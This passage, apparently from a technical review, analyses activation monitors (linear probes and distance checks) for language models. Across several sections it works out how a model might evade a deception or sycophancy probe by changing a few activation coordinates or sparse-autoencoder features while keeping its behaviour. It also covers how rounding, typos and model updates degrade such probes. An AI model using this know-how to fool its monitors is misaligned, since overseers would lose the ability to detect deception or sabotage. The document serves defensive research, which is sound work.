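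Simple probes worked despite the concentration of variance. Li and Subramani trained linear probes to read a word's grammatical form, such as singular or plural. In English, the probes' accuracy stayed near 90 to 100% across the layers, including those where one component holds over 90% of the variance. A monitor that kept only the leading components of such a layer to save computation could discard most of the information it needs.

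The Llama figures also help estimate how well a cellwise check would work, which depends on how well each coordinate can be predicted from the others. If 2,051 components hold 90% of the variance, the other 2,045 directions share the remaining 10%, so their variance is about a fifth of the average across all directions. If all coordinates have equal variance, a coordinate that moves alone then adds, on average, at least 2.8 times as much to D² as it would if the coordinates were independent. A move of 1.34 sd, which went unnoticed in the worked example, would be at least 2.2 times the sd of the prediction error.

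That is well below the limit of 4.7 sd. The true figure could be higher, because variance is also uneven within each group of directions. It could also be lower if the coordinates have different variances, because some of the concentration would then come from those differences alone and wouldn't help to predict one coordinate from another.

### What outliers do to a distance

When distances are unscaled, the extreme coordinate in the example far outweighs the rest. The first token's squared distance from the average of the other tokens is 64 million, compared with about 6,000 for an ordinary token. Any threshold loose enough to accept first tokens would accept nearly any change to the other tokens.

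Timkey and van Schijndel tried several corrections, and standardising worked best. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This made the similarity between two words' activations agree better with human judgements in almost every layer they tested. Both Mahalanobis distance and its diagonal version already include this scaling.

Standardising can also hide large changes if the reference set mixes first tokens with ordinary ones. In the example, the extreme coordinate has an average of 80 and an sd of about 800. On an ordinary token, a model could move that coordinate by 500 in either direction and stay within 0.8 sd of the average. If the probe gave the coordinate a weight of 0.01, the score would change by 5. A move that large might disrupt the model, but a check on individual coordinates would not catch it.

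Computing averages and standard deviations separately for the first token, or leaving that token out, fixes this. Designers should also be careful about dividing each activation vector by its length. Doing so helped distance monitors on images, but when one coordinate is 8,000, it accounts for almost all of the length, and the division shrinks the other coordinates to nearly zero.

A probe may work almost as well if it gives outlier coordinates no weight. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) removed the outlier coordinates from six models that turn texts into vectors for search and classification. For five of the models, search quality was within 0.001 of the result from removing the same number of other coordinates. For the sixth, which had 32 outliers among 4,096 coordinates, search quality was better after removing the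 outliers than after removing other coordinates.

### Why massive activations persist

A model trained to avoid a monitor could not simply remove its massive activations, because it needs them to perform well. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the six largest activations to zero in Pythia-160M, a small language model, cut accuracy from 41% to 21%, while zeroing six random ones left it at about 41%. The paper also cites an earlier finding that replacing massive activations with their average value does almost no harm. The values seem to act as constants, which would explain why they contain so little information about the text.

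The evidence on how much models need these massive values is somewhat inconsistent. When Raman and colleagues zeroed the massive values in the output of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.9 to about 21,600. When they zeroed massive values one step earlier inside the MLP, it rose only to 7.1. They report that the earlier edit also removes the later massive values, which makes the difference in results hard to explain. Timkey and van Schijndel may have found a small effect because they zeroed coordinates in the final layer. Raman and colleagues found that the last layers add values of the opposite sign to the same coordinates, which largely cancels the massive values.

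Changing the architecture can shrink these outliers, but they tend to reappear. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested the idea that they arise because one residual stream both holds intermediate work and accumulates the answer. Vemula split the stream in two and let the model read its answer only from a protected part. In a 290-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate in the protected part was still 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in an ordinary model. It was also more concentrated on the first token, and a stronger penalty on writing to the protected part concentrated it further.

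A simpler change, normalising two of the vectors used in attention, reduced the ratio to 6.8 and removed the concentration on the first token without clearly increasing prediction error. These models are small, but almost any transformer will probably have some outlier coordinates.

Mixing within a layer normally turns a change to one coordinate into a change to all of them, which makes a sparse change hard for a model to produce. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found an exception in how massive activations form. In Llama-3.2-1B, one of the 2,048 inputs to an early MLP reached 8.8 on the first token, while all the others were below 2. When that input is large, it activates almost exclusively one column of the MLP's output matrix, and most of that column's norm is in a few entries. The MLP therefore outputs a vector with a few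 very large coordinates, some as large as 400.

The output grows roughly with the square of the input, so a moderate change in one number produces a large change in a few others. Mao and colleagues confirmed this by feeding the MLP random numbers. Massive activations appeared when the largest number was in the critical position, but not when it was in either of two other positions. They found such an input in all six models they examined, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

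Trained weights can therefore write a nearly sparse change into the residual stream. If a probe gave heavy weight to one of those few coordinates, the model would already have a mechanism for changing it. That mechanism responds to a token's position, not to behaviour, and none of these studies tested whether training against a monitor would repurpose it.

### How few coordinates a classifier needs

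Research on image models gave the first systematic evidence that a small random sample of a layer's coordinates can stand in for the whole layer. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on random subsets of the 2,048 coordinates in the next-to-last layer of ResNet50. When sorting photographs into ten classes, a probe trained on 20% of the coordinates came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe trained on all 2,048. For large enough k, probes trained on k random coordinates did about as well as probes trained on the first k principal components.

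The probe needed more coordinates for harder tasks. To keep 90% of the accuracy it had with all coordinates, it needed about 10% of them for the ten-class task, half for a task with 100 classes, and 80% for one with 102 kinds of flower. Most monitors have only two classes, so they should need relatively few coordinates.

For language, the best evidence comes from text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) cut the embeddings of several models to their first few coordinates and trained a new classifier on those. The tasks included detecting toxic comments and judging whether a review was positive. For a model with 3,584 coordinates, accuracy barely fell when only eight remained. With two, the score was 76.3, slightly higher than a smaller model achieved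 with all 1,024. Choosing the coordinates at random instead of keeping the first few made no important difference.

Takeshita and colleagues removed a random half of the coordinates from their six models, and the models kept about 95% of their performance on classification and 90% on search. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2026) both removed coordinates and stored each remaining number with fewer bits. One model kept 99.5% of its classification score using at most 0.01% of the original storage, or about 11 bits per text. Search needs much finer distinctions, and none of the five models kept half of its search score at that size.

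There are two explanations for why removing coordinates does so little damage, and they have different consequences for a monitor. Tsukagoshi and Sasano attribute it to redundancy, meaning that many coordinates repeat the same information. Takeshita and colleagues instead found that many coordinates slightly lower performance. In one model, 430 of 1,024 made classification worse, so removing a random half discards harmful coordinates along with useful ones. This could explain why losing half does little damage, but it less easily explains why eight random coordinates do nearly as well as 3,584, which seems to require repetition. A monitor would also need repetition to recover the original value of an altered coordinate from the others.

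Redundancy doesn't protect a probe that is already in use. In the embedding studies, the researchers trained a new classifier each time they removed coordinates. But a probe in use has fixed weights, so changing the coordinates it weights most heavily lowers its score, even if many others contain the same information. A designer can benefit from redundancy by training probes on separate groups of coordinates and combining their votes. If eight coordinates were enough for each probe, 4,096 would provide 512 groups.

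Text embeddings are only a proxy for the activations a monitor reads, and they probably overstate how redundant those activations are. Developers train embedding models to summarise texts, and the prompt often states the classification task, so the whole vector can reflect the distinction being classified. Consistent with this, Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated that describing the basic structure of the 3,584-coordinate model's embeddings takes 22 dimensions with classification prompts and 32 to 36 with search prompts. A model that is deceiving a user receives no prompt to make its deception easy to read. The finding by Boxo and colleagues that deception occupies between 20 and nearly 100 directions is more direct evidence of redundancy, but it counts directions, not coordinates.

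Coordinates that a classifier can do without may still matter to the model. Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the coordinates from the last activation in Llama 3.1 8B, which the model converts into scores for the next token. Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 68% to 58%, but on school mathematics problems, which require many correct steps in a row, it fell from 76% to about 1%. A model that carelessly altered many coordinates to evade a monitor would risk losing the ability to carry out the behaviour it was hiding.

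### Probe weights on coordinates and on features

How easily a sparse change can evade a probe depends most directly on the probe's weights. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user, in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained one probe on raw activations and another on sparse-autoencoder features. The weights on raw activations clustered around zero with no outliers. Most of the weights on features were also close to zero, but a few were very large.

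The raw probe seems to fall between the two extremes in the worked example. Suppose its 4,096 weights follow a normal distribution, which matches the description, and the coordinates are again independent with an sd of 1. The ten largest weights add up to about 0.52, so bringing an activation down to the threshold from 3 units above it would require moving each of those ten coordinates by about 5.8 sd, compared with 19.2 sd for the even probe and 1.34 sd for the concentrated one.

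A limit of 4.7 sd on each coordinate would catch those ten moves. To stay below both that limit and the threshold on total distance, a model would have to change about 18 coordinates by 3.4 sd each, compared with about 170 coordinates for a probe with equal weights. Ordinary variation in the weights, even without outliers, therefore removes most of the protection that equal weights would give. This estimate ignores differences in variance between coordinates, which matter most where the probe puts weight on an outlier coordinate.

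O'Brien and colleagues also converted the feature probe's weights back into coordinates. About 3% of the coordinates held 20% of the total absolute weight, roughly twice the 9.5% that the top 3% would hold if the weights were normally distributed. A probe trained on features may therefore be somewhat easier to evade, even by changing coordinates.

This is a single study of one behaviour, and its reporting is careless in places. One passage gives the accuracy of the raw probe as 100% and that of the feature probe as 93 to 100%, but another gives about 60% and 80%. The paper also cites the feature probe's histograms as evidence about the raw probe, probably by mistake. The contrast in weights is plausible, since sparse autoencoders are designed to represent a concept with a few units, but the paper is weak evidence for the size of that contrast.

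If the contrast holds, concentrating the weight on a few features makes a monitor easier to read but also easier to evade with a sparse change. A designer can inspect a handful of heavily weighted features and judge whether they relate to sycophancy, which is hardly possible with thousands of small weights on coordinates. But suppose two active features contribute 2 and 1.5 to a score that is 3 above the threshold. Switching off both lowers the score by 3.5, which removes the flag while changing only two of perhaps 16,384 features.

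A check on individual features would not detect this, because zero is a feature's most common value. The corresponding change in the activation would normally involve every coordinate, so a second probe that reads coordinates directly might still detect it, unless its weights rely on the same two directions.

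## Intervention experiments: removing directions and features

A model that evades a monitor without changing its behaviour must change a part of its activations that the monitor reads but the behaviour doesn't depend on. A probe's accuracy and weights don't show how much of what the probe reads also affects the behaviour. To find out, researchers remove or add part of an activation while the model runs, then measure the effect on the probe and on the output.

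### How many directions the behaviour needs

Suppose that, near a given activation, the behaviour depends only on r weighted sums of the coordinates. Any change that leaves those sums unchanged then preserves the behaviour. If a share s of the probe's squared weight is perpendicular to the r directions that define the sums, the shortest change that lowers the score by m and preserves the behaviour has length m/√s. For the earlier margin of 3, this length is 3.2 if s is 90% and 30 if s is 1%.

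A sparse change must keep the r sums fixed and lower the score by m. That makes r + 1 conditions, so the change generally needs at least r + 1 coordinates. The following figures use the worked example with 4,096 independent coordinates, but with random weights for the probe and the r sums. With r = 5, six coordinates are enough in principle, but each would typically have to move by more than 100 sd. Using 100 randomly chosen coordinates instead reduces the typical move to 2 sd, almost the same as if the behaviour were allowed to change. With r = 1,000, no change to 1,000 or fewer coordinates leaves the behaviour exactly as it was.

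### Removing features that a truth probe reads

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the overlap for a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively, showed it factual statements and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe's AUROC was 0.98.

They split the layer-20 activation at the last prompt token into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features and ranked these in two ways. The probe ranking uses |w·dᵢ|, where dᵢ is the vector that feature i adds to the rebuilt activation per unit of activity. The model ranking uses the gradient, which measures how strongly the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" responds to a small change in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

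To remove a feature, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the activation and let the model continue. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The probe's reading, however, shifted more when they removed probe-only features (24%) than when they removed shared ones (5%).

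So some features affect the probe's score but have little effect on the answer. But a 24% shift may not be enough to remove a flag. In the worked example, the flagged activation scores 5.3 sd above the ordinary average and has to drop by 3 sd, or 57%, to avoid the flag. Tiwari and colleagues reported the size of the shift but did not count how many activations crossed a threshold.

They also selected the features that contribute most to the probe's score. This selection accounts for how active each feature is, since an inactive feature contributes nothing even if it points along w. The table shows the effect of removing 16 features of each kind, averaged over five runs.

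| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Highest on the probe ranking | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest on the model ranking | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features whose removal most lowered the probe's reading also mattered most to the answer, which favors a defender. Removing them flipped about as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1%. But the other 82% of answers stayed the same even though removing the whole direction left the probe nothing to read.

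A flipped answer also doesn't mean that the model stopped deceiving. In a breakdown of 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" 89% of the time and was right 40% of the time. This looks more like a habit of answering "True" than consistent lying. After 16 shared features were removed, the model was right only 33% of the time. If the monitored behaviour is giving wrong answers, the intervention made it more common. The flip rates therefore probably overstate how much of that behaviour an evader would lose.

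The study covers one model and one layer, and the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank in a stricter test. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, intervening on shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features.

They left a logistic-regression probe out of the main analysis because its most heavily weighted features depended on the strength of its weight penalty. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or more as the penalty changed, but at the extreme only about four of the top 30 features stayed the same. Two equally accurate probes can thus depend on different features, so a sparse change aimed at one may miss the other.

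### Removing a direction and training a new probe

When a probe stops working, the information it used may still be in the activation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested this on small models with four layers and 128 coordinates. The models learned three tasks: Parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even), S₃ (the combined result of a series of reorderings of three items) and Dyck-2 (how deeply the current bracket is nested). Some of the models were transformers and the others were recurrent networks, which carry a running state from token to token. Mamba is a recent design of that kind.

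Jiang trained a probe to read the correct answer from a layer, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. On Dyck-2, probe accuracy at the transformer's first layer was 1.000 before and after the removal. On Parity, accuracy at Mamba's last layer was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Across 15 combinations of task and architecture with four training runs each, 58 of the 60 new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

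Suppose, for example, that the activation stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe's input is now always zero, but a new probe can recover y fully from the second coordinate. This recovery shows that the layer holds the information redundantly.

To measure this redundancy, Jiang repeated the procedure until new probes did no better than chance or 100 directions had been removed. The table shows the results for two architectures. "Task accuracy lost" is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappeared, and the last column gives the loss from removing the same number of random directions.

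| Task and chance level | Model | Layer | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Task accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2, 9% | Transformer | 1st | 100 | 31% | 93% | 59% |
| Dyck-2, 9% | Mamba | 3rd | 100 | 45% | 70% | 31% |
| Parity, 50% | Transformer | 4th | 96 | 66% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, 50% | Mamba | 4th | 72 | 51% | 46% | 0% |
| S₃, 17% | Transformer | 4th | 96 | 19% | 97% | 4% |
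| S₃, 17% | Mamba | 4th | 97 | 22% | 97% | 1% |

Preventing every linear probe from working required removing most of the layer's 128 directions, which usually ruined the model's performance. In one of the Parity runs with Mamba, however, removing only 23 directions left new probes at chance, and the model still solved the task as well as before. In that run, the model didn't need anything a linear probe could read at that layer to solve the task.

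Removing only the first probe's direction usually did much less harm. The main text reports losses of 0 to 4.9% on Parity and S₃, but an appendix reports 19% and 32% for two of the Parity models, and these figures are hard to reconcile. On Dyck-2, the loss was about a third.

Redundancy therefore helps a defender only if they retrain the probe. After each change to the model, a developer can run the same labelled transcripts through it, record the new activations and fit a new probe, which will find any copy that survived. This depends on the model processing the old transcripts the way it processes its own misbehaviour.

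A developer who can't retrain often could use the redundancy in advance by training a second probe on what remains after removing the first one's direction, then a third, and so on. In the worked example, to lower 20 such probes by 3 units each, the model must change its activations along 20 perpendicular directions. The total change is at least 13.4 units long, compared with 3 for one probe. The smallest such change adds about 180 to D², and the distance monitor still misses it about two times in three.

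Whether a retrained probe can recover the label depends on which direction is removed. In (y, y), which holds two copies of the label y, removing the shared direction (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), and no new probe can recover y. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found a similar contrast when they probed language models for whether an answer is correct. They searched for the most damaging direction, and removing it reduced the AUROC to chance in all five models tested. When they instead removed the directions of ordinary probes one after another, detection got worse step by step, with the largest drop after the first removal. Pressure from one frozen probe pushes activations along that probe's direction, which may not be the shared one.

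### Pushing activations along a probe's direction

Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, also tests how closely the model's behaviour depends on the probe's direction. If it depends closely, adding enough of that direction to change the probe's classification should also change the model's output.

Cho and colleagues found that pushing activations along the correctness direction had a modest effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The error rate moved from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while random directions moved it by less than one point. They also looked for the smallest set of directions along which swapping the activations' components between a correct and an incorrect answer reverses the predicted correctness, and found that one to five directions worked best. In the calculation above, an r of five would leave a lot of room for sparse evasion,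 but this r covers only the judgement of correctness. A model also has to keep writing coherent text, which surely needs many more directions.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) scaled their pushes so that one unit moves the average harmless activation to the average activation with the behaviour present. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pushes of up to two units barely changed how deceptive the model's replies were in new scenarios. Deception scores on a ten-point scale rose by at most 1.4 points from 2.1 in one set of scenarios and 1.3 points from 6.7 in another. Pushes could change the model's own judgement much more. When asked whether a conversation was high-stakes, the model shifted its answer by more than the usual difference between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, while its own replies hardly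 changed.

So activations can cross the gap that a probe measures while behaviour stays about the same. But Bajwa and Poesio pushed only harmless cases toward the behaviour, whereas an evader has to move its activations in the opposite direction while it misbehaves. They also averaged only 24 replies per setting and relied on a single AI judge that they hadn't checked against human judgments.

Failed steering is only limited evidence that a direction is irrelevant. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, pushed activations along the directions of hallucination probes in seven models and corrected none of the false answers. Their probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and they pushed at only one layer and one token. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the directions were irrelevant or the push was badly set.

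### Behaviour controlled by a few neurons

Other experiments found causes concentrated in very few neurons, which are the numbers inside an MLP between its two main matrices. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activity.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how this model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They estimated each neuron's influence on the choice of verb, left the most influential ones unchanged and fixed all the others at their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost fully, and fixing only those 200 nearly removed it.

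They then asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons and picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions made sense, in six groups. Scaling a whole group up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For a majority of the 50 questions, scaling the activity of a single neuron at layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

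A model can therefore change its behaviour substantially with one neuron, but this moves the residual stream along one direction, which normally changes all 4,096 coordinates. Consistent with this, Arora and colleagues found that the verb circuit was about 100 times larger when they looked for it among the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs than when they looked among the neurons.

If a few neurons caused a behaviour, reading them would help a monitor, because the model couldn't alter them without altering the behaviour. But neurons that can be used to detect a behaviour don't necessarily cause it. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than one neuron in 1,000 is enough to detect hallucinations, and that amplifying these neurons makes models more compliant. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160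 neurons. A probe that used only nine of them detected wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.811. Setting those nine to zero lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, and setting random neurons in the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%.

Cavus and colleagues did not retest the probe afterwards, but with its nine inputs set to zero, it would give every answer the same score. The model would still give wrong answers, slightly more often than before. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to evasion by changing a few dimensions, and it would work because the monitor uses so few.

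In the same data, 19 of the 22 selected neurons across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the probe did not use. The penalty on absolute weights had led to a more or less arbitrary choice of one neuron from each group of similar ones. With a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, the top-ranked neurons were mostly different, with an overlap of 0 to 25%. A probe trained with this second penalty would keep much of its signal after losing nine neurons.

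Safety behaviour can be redundant too. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that removing the 50 most important safety neurons from Qwen3-4B changed the wording of its refusals but produced no harmful content.

### Redundant signals, concentrated causes and the choice of layer

The two views are compatible, because a model can compute a result with a few neurons and then leave traces of it in many directions, any of which a probe can read. The evidence for redundancy is broader, covering correctness, hallucination and the formal tasks. The best evidence for concentrated causes comes from grammar and state capitals, and nobody has shown that deception depends on one neuron. A typical probe therefore probably reads some traces that the behaviour does not depend on.

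The layer where a probe reads a behaviour most accurately may be a poor place to detect a model that is evading the probe. Jiang trained two small pretrained models further on Dyck-2. Probes were most accurate at the last layer, but removing a probe's direction reduced task accuracy most at an earlier layer. In Pythia-160M, accuracy fell by 19% at the last layer and 30% four layers earlier. In Mamba-130M, it fell by 0.7% at the last layer and 46% four layers earlier. These figures varied a lot between training runs, but Bajwa and Poesio found a similar gap. Their probes for high-stakes situations and for sycophancy worked best at layers 20 and 19 of 32, while steering affected the model's own judgement most at layers 6 to 10.

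By the last layers, the model may already have used the information, so erasing what remains of it would have little effect on the model's behaviour. Designers usually pick the layer where a probe is most accurate. They could also remove each candidate probe's direction and prefer a layer where this disrupts the behaviour, even if the probe is somewhat less accurate there.

### From an experimenter's edit to a trained model

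Editing a model's activations to lower the monitor's score while preserving the behaviour proves that such activations exist, but not that training would find weights that produce them.

Ablation can also make evasion look harder than it is. When an experimenter removes a direction that the later layers use, the output suffers because those layers haven't changed. Training can change them too, so the behaviour may stop depending on that direction. In the (y, y) example, removing the first coordinate breaks the model if the later layers use it, but further training could make them use the second instead.

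Features can also offset each other's effects. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 96 of the shared features, 31% of answers flipped, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the remaining 30 pushed the answers in the opposite direction. A trained model could use such offsets to lower a monitor's score without changing its answer.

However, most of these experiments measured a single word or a short answer, and small disturbances add up over a long task. If sabotage took 50 independent decisions and each had a 6% chance of changing, all 50 would stay the same only about 5% of the time.

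## Accidental changes: rounding, typos and model updates

Activations also change when nobody is trying to evade a monitor, such as when a server rounds numbers differently, a user mistypes a word, or a developer updates the model without updating the monitor. The model's behaviour often stays much the same, as it would have to in an evasion, so these cases give a baseline for how much activations can change before a monitor's decisions do. Rounding changes nearly every coordinate by a tiny amount, a typo strongly changes the activations at a few tokens, and an update can shift activations in a similar way on every input.

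### Rounding

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. On a graphics processor, that order can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes at once. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how this affects probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each of 768 probes to detect spam or judge the sentiment of film reviews, using one number format and batch size, then tested it with others.

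In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size moved the activation at the last prompt token by 0.5 to 1.3% of its length, depending on the model. The typical coordinate moved by two to four of the smallest steps the format can represent. Across all changes of format and batch size, 0.076% of the probes' decisions at that token flipped. Changing only the batch size flipped 0.14% of decisions in bfloat16 and none of 201,960 in float32, a more precise format.

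Small random changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum. In the worked example, an activation with 4,096 coordinates is about 64 units long. A 1% change is 0.64 units long and moves a typical coordinate by 0.01. If all of these changes lowered the score of a probe with equal weights, the score would fall by 4,096 × 0.01/64 = 0.64. If their signs are random, about half of them raise the score, and it typically changes by only √4,096 × 0.01/64 = 0.01.

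A decision flips only if the score was already about that close to the threshold. For a probe that is 90% accurate on two equally common classes with normally distributed scores, this happens on about 0.14% of inputs. The exact match with Khatri's bfloat16 figure is partly luck, but the calculation gives the right order of magnitude.

Khatri also checked whether the noise has a consistent direction. If larger batches pushed activations steadily in one direction, the change from a batch of 4 to a batch of 16 would be about the sum of the changes from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. In all 224 comparisons, the change from 4 to 16 was about as large as either smaller step alone. The flips were also balanced between the two classes.

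Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this cancellation. To change a linear classifier's decision in d dimensions, a move in a random direction must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest move that works, or 64 times as long when d is 4,096. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives a similar result for other kinds of random noise, provided the classifier's weights are chosen at random.

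Coordinates with extreme values can weaken this protection, because rounding errors grow with a number's size. Near 8,000, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 32 apart, so one such coordinate can add more rounding error to an evenly weighted score than all the ordinary coordinates combined. Extreme values can also break a model. In Gemma-3-4B, some values exceeded 65,504, the largest float16 can hold, and every activation Khatri recorded from the middle layer onward became unusable.

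### Monitors that compare neighbours

Some distance-based monitors, such as the local outlier factor, depend on which reference activations are closest to the new one. Suppose the worked example has 1,500 reference activations. The tenth and eleventh nearest are both about 88 units away, and their distances typically differ by only 0.03. Rounding changes each distance by about 0.01, which is sometimes enough to swap their order. Mahalanobis distance has no such near-ties, and the same rounding changes D² by about 1, compared with its ordinary standard deviation of 90.5.

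Khatri compared each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after changing the batch size in bfloat16, and found an average overlap of 0.95. Smaller neighbourhoods were less stable. But Khatri did not test a neighbour-based monitor, and swapping two almost equally distant neighbours may barely affect such a monitor's score.

### When rounding changes the text

Rounding matters much more once the model starts writing. The model chooses each token from more than 100,000 options, and the top two often have nearly equal scores. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed in 25%.

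When all the changes of format and batch size are pooled, the probes' decisions at the twentieth token flipped in 12.9% of cases where the texts had diverged and 0.15% of cases where they had matched. Most of the flips therefore happened because the probes were applied to different text. Accuracy understates how many decisions flip, because new errors replace old ones. At that token it changed by only 0.31 points, although 2.76% of decisions flipped.

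Khatri used easy tasks and small batches. Accidental changes would probably affect a safety monitor more on harder cases, where more scores lie close to the threshold.

### Typos and sparsity over tokens

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced single letters in prompts to three models with characters from neighbouring keys. At the altered token, the activation kept about the same length but rotated by 43 to 56° on average. A rotation of 50° changes the activation by 2 sin 25° = 0.85 of its length, compared with about 0.01 for rounding.

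They compare this with the 34.6° angle between activations from unrelated prompts. The comparison exaggerates the effect of typos, because the 34.6° comes from the marker that ends the user's message, which is the same token in every prompt, while a typo replaces one token with another.

The models usually understood the message despite the typo. In an example from Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Paris" when asked about the capital of "Crance". The disturbance faded to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

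A probe that reads only the end of the message is therefore most vulnerable to typos near the end. David and colleagues trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate harmless from malicious messages, then added small errors in spelling, capitalisation and punctuation, averaging 3.3 characters per message. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, even with the threshold reset for the altered messages. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Most malicious messages kept nearly the same score, but the scores of one in 20 fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small nonlinear probe at the same token did no better, and its recall fell by 12.5 points.

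A typo's effect is sparse over tokens, which is different from being sparse over coordinates. In a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate, a typo strongly alters a few rows. A 50° rotation probably changes most of the cells in each of those rows, although David and colleagues did not count them. Typos are therefore closer to casewise contamination, which alters whole rows, than to the cellwise contamination caused by sparse changes to coordinates.

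The remedies for typos rely on clean rows. Probes that pooled over the whole message lost at most 0.5 points of recall to the small errors. When every second word contained a typo, too few clean rows remained, and these probes lost 3.8 to 16.8 points. The probe that took a plain average lost the most.

A probe that reads a single token can avoid most of the damage by reading a slightly later one. David and colleagues added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the activation at its end, and discarded the added text before the model replied. With a probe retrained for this position, the errors lowered recall by 0.6 points instead of 12. A probe kept at the original position but trained on messages with similar errors still lost 3.7 points.

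Pooling and reading later would not protect as well against changes to the model's weights, because these can alter the activations at every token, including those of the added text.

Unfamiliar kinds of messages hurt the probe's performance more than typos did. On seven datasets left out of training, the probe caught an average of only 39% of malicious messages at a 1% false-positive rate, before any typos were added.

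### Model updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and kept the probes fixed while the models changed. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse.

Some updates used quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small correction to its weight matrices. The developer can keep the correction separate or merge it into the weights. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model. The table shows what happened to the fixed probes, with each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training run counted separately.

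| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization is a coarser kind of rounding, and it did about as little harm. Fine-tuning did much more, but the damage varied by monitor. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of monitors for personal information, compared with 8% for monitors for requests to refuse.

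In most cases the information was still there, but the old probe no longer detected it well. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 tests. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 damaged cases tested, though the standard was lenient, since a case counted as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or its AUROC exceeded 0.70. However, the AUROC for personal information returned almost exactly to its original level.

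Retraining the probe doesn't always recover as much performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe while reinforcement learning improved a model's coding. The fixed probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes retrained at each stage fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the drop.

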